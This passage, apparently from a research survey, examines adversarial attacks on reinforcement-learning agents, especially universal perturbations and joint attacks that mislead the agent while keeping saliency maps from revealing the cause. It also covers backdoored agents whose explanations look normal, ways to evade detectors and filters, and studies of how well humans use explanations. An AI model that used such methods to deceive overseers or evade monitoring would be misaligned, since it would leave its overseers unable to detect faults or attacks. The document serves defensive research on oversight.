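In a game like Pong, much of the background has the same colour in every frame. If the attacker adds 0.12 to a background pixel, a program that stores the normal background could detect the change in a single frame, without using the agent or its saliency map.

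For an agent with a camera, the background changes constantly and the defender would have to average over many frames. If the attacker adds $\delta$ to all of them, the average observation is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(s_t + \delta) = \bar{s} + \delta$$

If a pixel's brightness normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the perturbation raises it by 0.01, its average over 400 independent frames would typically be two standard errors above a known clean average. Combining many pixels could reveal the pattern in fewer frames. The defender would need clean frames from similar scenes, because a change in lighting could also shift the average.

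Subtracting each frame from the next would not reveal a perturbation that is always present, because $\delta$ would cancel out. Subtraction would work better against an attack on 10% of steps, since the same pattern would appear in the differences each time the attack started and disappear when it stopped.

The attacker could respond by switching between several universal perturbations, like the five nearly perpendicular ones that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found for one classifier. Five such patterns of equal length, used equally often, would have an average only about 45% as long as each one. Averaging would then be less effective, but each pattern would still repeat, and the attacker would have to prepare five perturbations that all mislead the saliency map.

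### When the attacker knows the defence

A defence can look effective simply because the attack used to test it was unaware of it. *ARB4WM* illustrates this with three filters that process each frame before the agent receives it: JPEG compression, median filtering (which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours) and added Gaussian noise. It measures how much of the lost return each filter recovers:

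$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{R_{\text{defended}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}$$

If an attack lowers the return from 900 to 300 and a filter raises it to 600, the recovery is 0.5. A negative value means the filter lowered the return further.

Across eight tasks, JPEG compression and median filtering recovered the most when the attacker did not account for them. In the adaptive test, the attacker computed the perturbation through the filter, using approximate gradients where necessary, and both filters lost much of their benefit. Gaussian noise lost less, but only because it had recovered little in the first test. The filters helped most in a plate-sliding task, where the objects remain recognizable after filtering, and least in balancing a pole on a cart, where the agent depends on fine details that a filter can blur.

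These attacks computed a new perturbation for each frame. An attacker using a universal perturbation could account for a fixed filter when preparing the perturbation, without extra computation during play, so filtering would probably not stop this attack either.

Robust training is similarly limited because it protects the agent only against the kind and size of perturbation it was trained on, as shown by the Pong agent's collapse between budgets of 0.01 and 0.02. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that retraining a classifier on universal perturbations did not stop them from computing new ones that worked. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* replaces small pixel changes with realistic frames, produced by an image-generating model, that show the agent a different situation from the real one. It reports defeating existing defences, including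 robust training.

*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* suggests combining two defences by using the detector AD³ to stop a game when robust training fails. With a perturbation budget of 0.02, the robustly trained Pong agent lost every game under the universal attacks. AD³ raised an alarm before the end of every attacked game, so stopping at the alarm would have avoided every loss. But the attacks in this test perturbed the whole episode and were not designed to evade the detector.

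None of these studies tested a defence against a universal attack on an agent's explanations. The smoothing, certification and ranking methods were tested on classifiers. AD³ and robust training were tested against attacks on actions, and the filters in *ARB4WM* against perturbations made for individual frames. A direct test would fit a new joint perturbation to each defended agent, with the defence included in the attacker's objective. It would then compare how often the perturbation changes the action while keeping the map from showing the cause, with and without the defence.

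## What explanations can show a human overseer

A misleading saliency map does harm only if somebody relies on it. The person responsible for an agent might use a map for several purposes, each of which requires something different from it: finding bugs, deciding whether the agent is fit for use, spotting an attack in progress, or working out why something went wrong.

| Use | What the map has to do | Attack that would defeat it |
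|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs | Show which inputs the agent relies on, over many frames | An agent poisoned so that its maps hide a faulty cue |
| Deciding whether to trust the agent | Stay accurate in situations the overseer has not checked | A poisoned agent, or a backdoor whose maps look normal without the trigger |
| Spotting an attack | Highlight an altered region while the agent is running | A joint attack |
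| Reconstructing an incident | Explain one recorded decision, including the influence of earlier frames | A joint or explanation-only attack on that frame |

Computing time also limits live oversight. Huber, Limmer and André, in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, allowed up to three seconds to compute one map. A game running at 60 frames per second shows 180 frames in that time, so an overseer could use maps like these to check only a small sample of decisions live, though a developer or an investigator can wait. A misleading map can also do more harm in oversight than in development, because an overseer who finds nothing wrong on it may approve a dangerous agent, while a developer who follows a false lead only loses time.

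The universal attack of Huai and colleagues threatens the last two uses, although their evidence that it makes a map misleading comes from one frame of Pong. All four uses also require maps to be informative when nobody is interfering with them, and researchers have found reasons to doubt that they are.

### Maps that ignore the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the saliency maps of image classifiers depend on what the classifier has learned. One test, described earlier, randomized the network's weights layer by layer. The other compared the maps of a properly trained network with those of a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorized over 95% of them.

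Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass. It failed the weight test because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. The maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without using a trained network.

Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomized several blocks of the network, although the signs of the scores no longer had any relation to the original ones. The method multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline, black pixels score zero whatever the network does, and a white digit on a black background always shows up. Many Atari games also have black backgrounds, so a map made this way might outline the ball and paddles even for an untrained agent.

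*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, reporting that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images used. It proposes tasks in which each image contains several objects but only one determines the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and passed on these tasks, so a failed check may be partly due to the images.

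Huber and colleagues ran the weight test on agents, using 1,000 states from each of four Atari games. Most methods passed, but the local blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues depended little on the output layer, which turns the network's features into a value for each action. This happened because the method scores each spot by half the sum of the squared changes in the outputs for all actions. If blurring a spot changes only the output for "fire", by 3, the spot scores 4.5 even though the value of the chosen action, "up", stays the same. When the researchers scored only the change in the chosen action's value, the map depended much more on the output layer.

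Passing these tests is weak evidence that an explanation method is secure. Plain gradients passed both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests, yet small random noise can largely scramble the maps they produce.

### Whether the highlighted pixels matter

Huber and colleagues also used the insertion metric. They restored a covered frame 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame per step, and plotted the agent's output for the action it had originally chosen. They then measured the area under the curve, which is larger when the map ranks the pixels well.

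The agents were DQNs playing Pac-Man (the paper's name for Ms. Pacman), Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. The table shows the average area when the measured output is the advantage, which concerns the choice between actions. SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) is designed to find features that affect the chosen action more than the other actions. The random map ranks pixels by chance. The figures can be compared only within the same game and the same kind of covering.

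| Game | Blurring, black covering | SARFA, black covering | Random map, black covering | Blurring, random covering | SARFA, random covering | Random map, random covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.06 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.07 | −1.52 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

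SARFA beat the random map by a wide margin when the covering was black, but did worse than the random map in all four games when the covering was made of random pixel values. The researchers had tuned the methods to do well on this metric, so careless settings are unlikely to explain the failures.

Much of the reversal comes from how SARFA itself removes information. The version in the table blacks out parts of the frame. A version that blurs them scored above the random map with random covering (1.12 in Pac-Man, 0.73 in Frostbite and 1.02 in Space Invaders), but only about level with it with black covering. Each map seems to measure how the agent reacts to one particular way of removing information.

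If the patch in Huai and colleagues' attack is nearly black, as their printed formula implies, blacking it out would barely change the image. A map made by blacking out regions would then fail to highlight the patch, so an overseer looking for it could miss it even if the attacker had made no effort to hide it.

The benchmark also found that methods differ in what they explain. Most of them regularly highlighted the game's score display, which helps to predict how much reward the agent will collect. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined did, presumably because the score is of little use in choosing the next move. An overseer who wants to know why an agent turned left needs the kind of map SARFA produces.

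### Testing what people infer from a map

Even a map that ranks pixels correctly does not show what the agent has learned about the objects in them. People infer that themselves, and the 46 claims that Atrey, Clary and Jensen surveyed in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* show how rarely researchers check the inference. In all 46, researchers took a bright region to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps from other runs of the game. The largest group was 21 untested claims based on Jacobian maps, the kind Huai and colleagues used for their Pong illustration.

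Some claims could hardly be tested. One paper states that its agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and it is unclear what experiment could show that an agent had *not* misunderstood something. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating claims in a fixed form instead: a set of objects is salient, which implies that the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. Each part can then be tested with a prediction that could fail.

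To test such predictions, they changed the game rather than the picture. Blurring or covering pixels produces frames that the game would never draw, and the network's response to them may mean little. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games with adjustable internal states, to move the objects and let the game draw the new frame. They distinguish three kinds of change:

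- A **distortion** alters the pixels but not the game, as an adversarial perturbation does.
- A **semantics-preserving** change alters the game but keeps the concept of interest intact, for example by mirroring a symmetrical scene.
- A **fat-hand** change also alters something else that matters, as when the experimenter teleports the player next to an enemy.

The second kind is a fair test because, if an agent has learned to recognise an object, the saliency should follow the object when it moves. The researchers trained A2C agents without memory, made Jacobian, perturbation and object saliency maps, and tested three hypotheses.

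In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and can open a tunnel that lets the ball get behind the wall. The agent's response appears to depend on where the tunnel is, which would not be explained by a general habit of aiming at tunnels, as people often attribute to trained agents. The map of one frame shows a bright patch at the tunnel. When the researchers slid the whole wall sideways, the patch faded as the wall moved left and grew stronger as it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the pattern.

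In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the score display was often as bright as the player. Perhaps the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorized route. To test this, the researchers reset the score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. They averaged the results over 50 runs of up to 1,000 steps. All four changes affected the agent's reward, mostly because it died early, and the erratic scores did the most harm. But the saliency of the score display followed almost the same course in every case. Changes in reward and saliency were weakly correlated (0.04 to 0.27), and only one correlation was statistically significant.

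The score display was bright on the map, which was a useful clue because the agent did depend on it. But the map could not show whether the displayed number was helping the agent or causing it to die. If the display is always bright, an attacker could overwrite its digits and damage the agent's play, and an overseer would see the same bright rectangle as usual.

In Amidar, enemies close to the player seemed brighter on the saliency maps, as though the agent had learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 ordinary frames, the researchers found no consistent relation between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency. One of the five enemies did show the expected pattern, with a correlation of −0.275 and a very small p-value, although the paper says there was no correlation. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, that correlation shrank to −0.028, and none of the five correlations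 differed significantly from zero. The p-values imply only about 130 measurements per enemy, so a weak effect remains possible.

None of the three hypotheses held up as stated. The researchers picked behaviours that were popular, odd or interesting, and tested agents in only two games, so this result can't be used to estimate how many of the survey's other claims would fail. The maps may still have been correct, since a map can accurately mark the tunnel as important in one frame even if a person wrongly concludes from it that the agent understands tunnels.

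### What people can do with an explanation

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), Towers, Du and colleagues asked 100 people to work out what an agent was trying to do. The researchers trained Ms. Pacman agents with four reward functions, so that one agent ate dots, one went after energy pills and ghosts, one tried to survive and one tried to lose a life as fast as possible. Participants saw a frame with an explanation of the agent's decision and picked one of the four goals, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

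There were four kinds of explanation: a video of the agent acting in a similar situation during training, a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps, a sentence naming its next action, and a SARFA saliency map. Each received 400 answers.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers marked "confident" or "very confident" | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
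| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

People shown the saliency map did no better than guessing, but they were confident in nearly half of their answers. Their errors followed a pattern, and the most common answer for every goal was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose a life, people answered 37 times out of 100 that it was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people looked at the highlighted features and thought of the goal for which they themselves would find those features important.

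The test put the saliency map at a disadvantage, because the map is meant to explain the next action, not a long-term goal. The study also had no group that saw the frames without explanations, several participants said they were confused, and the survey had no attention checks after it began. The overconfidence is still a problem for oversight, because an attacker may not need to make a map very convincing if people feel sure of what it means when they are guessing.

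Video also did well in a study of fault-finding. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a tool that lets people request clips of an agent by describing how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. One of the paper's agents played Frogger and sometimes hopped backwards for no apparent reason, so a user could ask for clips in which it did this with a clear road ahead. In a debugging task, participants with some knowledge of AI did better with this tool than with a fixed selection of clips. They also formed their own hypotheses about the agent and used further clips to test them.

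The largest of these studies, with 270 people, involved agents that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker forced them to take bad actions. The study appears in *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which summarizes an agent's behaviour as a graph. Each node stands for a group of similar states, described in English, and each arrow shows an action and how often it leads from one node to another. Each node also gives estimates of future reward and of future penalties for breaking safety rules.

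Participants answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. Some saw only the two estimates at particular moments, others a graph without the estimates, and others the full xSRL graph. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Explanation | Agent without a safety mechanism | Agent with a safety mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
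| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| xSRL (both) | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The graph helped people understand the unprotected agent, but adding the estimates to it made no difference. For the protected agents, xSRL scored 3.7 percentage points higher than the plain graph, which is about one standard error with 270 answers in each cell. The paper reports 73.7% for the plain graph, but its breakdown by safety mechanism implies 64.5%, so one of its figures must be wrong and the lead may be larger. Shefin and colleagues treat the result as confirming that combining the graph with the estimates is best.

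Participants had also watched videos of the agent succeeding, failing under attack, and succeeding with a safety mechanism. No group saw only the videos, so it is hard to tell how much any of the explanations added. The study also did not include saliency maps, so it supports only the more general idea that people understand an agent better from its behaviour over time than from information about single moments. The results of Towers and colleagues also fit this idea.

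### Saliency maps as hypotheses or as evidence

Atrey and colleagues conclude that a saliency map is a tool for exploration. It can suggest what might be influencing an agent, but an experiment is needed to test that hypothesis. Most papers in their survey instead use saliency maps as evidence without such an experiment.

The common practice has some merit. Greydanus and colleagues did identify agents that relied on planted "hint pixels" by looking at maps, although they had planted the pixels themselves and knew what to look for. Experiments can also be impractical. Researchers can rearrange a game of Breakout as often as they like, but they can't treat the same sepsis patient again under different conditions. They can still give the agent an edited copy of the patient's record and see whether its recommendation changes. This test is easy to run, and it shows what made the agent choose an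 action, which is usually what an investigator wants to know.

There is therefore a stronger case for treating maps as hypotheses to test, but this protects an overseer much better against false leads than against omissions. Suppose a patch in the corner makes a Pong agent move the wrong way, but the map highlights the opponent's paddle. An investigator can edit the paddle and see whether the agent then moves the right way. If it does, they have found a cause, and if not, they know to keep looking. Someone monitoring a game that looks normal has no reason to investigate. If they tested anything, it would be the highlighted regions, and the attack works by keeping the map from highlighting the corner.

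The overseer could avoid this by searching without the map, covering each part of the frame in turn and checking whether the agent's action changes. An 80 × 80 frame divides into 16 blocks of 20 × 20 pixels. A DQN agent in the real-time attack study took about 0.4 milliseconds per decision, so at that speed checking every block would take about 6.4 milliseconds, less than the time between frames. Covering the ball would also change the action in many clean frames, so the overseer would still have to tell suspicious changes from normal ones. No study described here has tried this search against a universal attack.

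### Explanations without saliency maps

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) explains a single action by identifying which nearby states would have led to the same action and which would not. Explanations based on the smallest change that alters a decision are called counterfactual, and Saulières notes that they are under-represented in work on reinforcement learning. STACHE only needs to query the agent's action in a given state, without access to its gradients or weights.

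The state has to be a short list of facts, such as a taxi's coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. The distance between two states is

$$d(s,s') = \sum_{j \in \text{numbers}} |x_j - x'_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{categories}} \mathbb{1}[x_j \neq x'_j]$$

so moving the taxi by one square counts as 1, and so does changing the passenger's location. Starting from the state in question, STACHE looks at all states at distance 1, asks the agent for its action in each, and continues outwards from those where the action is the same. The connected set of such states is the "robustness region". The nearest states with a different action are the "minimal counterfactuals". The search cannot miss the nearest of these, because every state on a shortest path to it is closer to the start and must therefore have the original action.

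In a taxi game with 500 possible states, a well-trained agent about to pick up a passenger had a robustness region of three states, which differed only in the destination. A region this small is appropriate because a pickup makes sense only when the taxi and passenger are in the same place. When the same agent was driving south towards a passenger, its region contained 125 states. A half-trained agent in that position drove north, and any change to the state altered its action. The size of a region is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the action requires.

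Within its chosen list of facts, STACHE reports exactly what the agent would do, so there is no gradient for an attacker to distort. However, Elashkin and Grumberg did not test it against attacks or with human users. How well it would work under attack probably depends on the input the overseer gives it. If a patch in the frame made the agent move the paddle up, and the overseer then queried the agent with the true positions of the ball and paddles, the agent would choose "down". The mismatch with the recorded action would show that something outside the list was responsible, but the overseer could check this only if the system had stored the true state separately from the frames the agent received.

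A poisoned agent would be harder to catch. A trigger such as a small square in the corner is not on the list of facts STACHE uses, so the search would never produce it. STACHE also tests the agent on hypothetical states that may never occur in play, and an attacker could train the agent to choose harmless-looking actions in those states without lowering its score. Hegde and colleagues have shown with other models that altering a model can make explanations based only on its outputs misleading. Another limit is that the method works on short lists of facts, and Elashkin and Grumberg warn that counterfactuals made of raw pixels may be hard to interpret.

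The existing evidence on xSRL's robustness is not encouraging. Shefin and colleagues found that its graph predicted the agent's actual action 63.4% of the time when the agent was not under attack. For the same agent under attack, a second graph was right only 42.8% of the time, even though they had built it from attacked episodes. For agents with safety mechanisms, the predictions were right only 32% to 34% of the time. Shefin and colleagues claim in their introduction that the error in the risk estimates is less than 33.5%, but the errors they report range from 33.2% to 62.8%.

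That attack forced the agent's actions but was not designed to falsify the graph. An attack like the one Huai and colleagues propose might not show up in the graph. Each node averages over many states, so if an attack raised the estimated risk from 0.1 to 0.5 in a tenth of a node's states, the node's average would rise only to 0.14. An attacker who acts only when mistakes are harmless would not raise the risk that much. The network that estimates the risk could also give wrong estimates if it receives the same altered observations as the agent.

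### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Software that recommends treatments for sepsis would probably be in this class, because it would be a medical device that needs an outside assessment. An agent that plays Atari games is not. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

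Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, override or stop the system, and interpret its output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". The Act does not require saliency maps or set an accuracy standard for such tools. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Participants in Towers and colleagues' study were overconfident, which suggests that people can also rely too much on explanations.

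Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples. The article describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake.

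A joint attack on an agent fits that description because it causes a wrong action. An explanation-only attack fits less well because it falsifies only the overseer's map and leaves the model's output correct. One could argue that a map supplied with the system counts as part of its output, or that a tool an attacker can falsify does not provide the effective oversight that Article 14 requires. But neither article mentions attacks on explanations.
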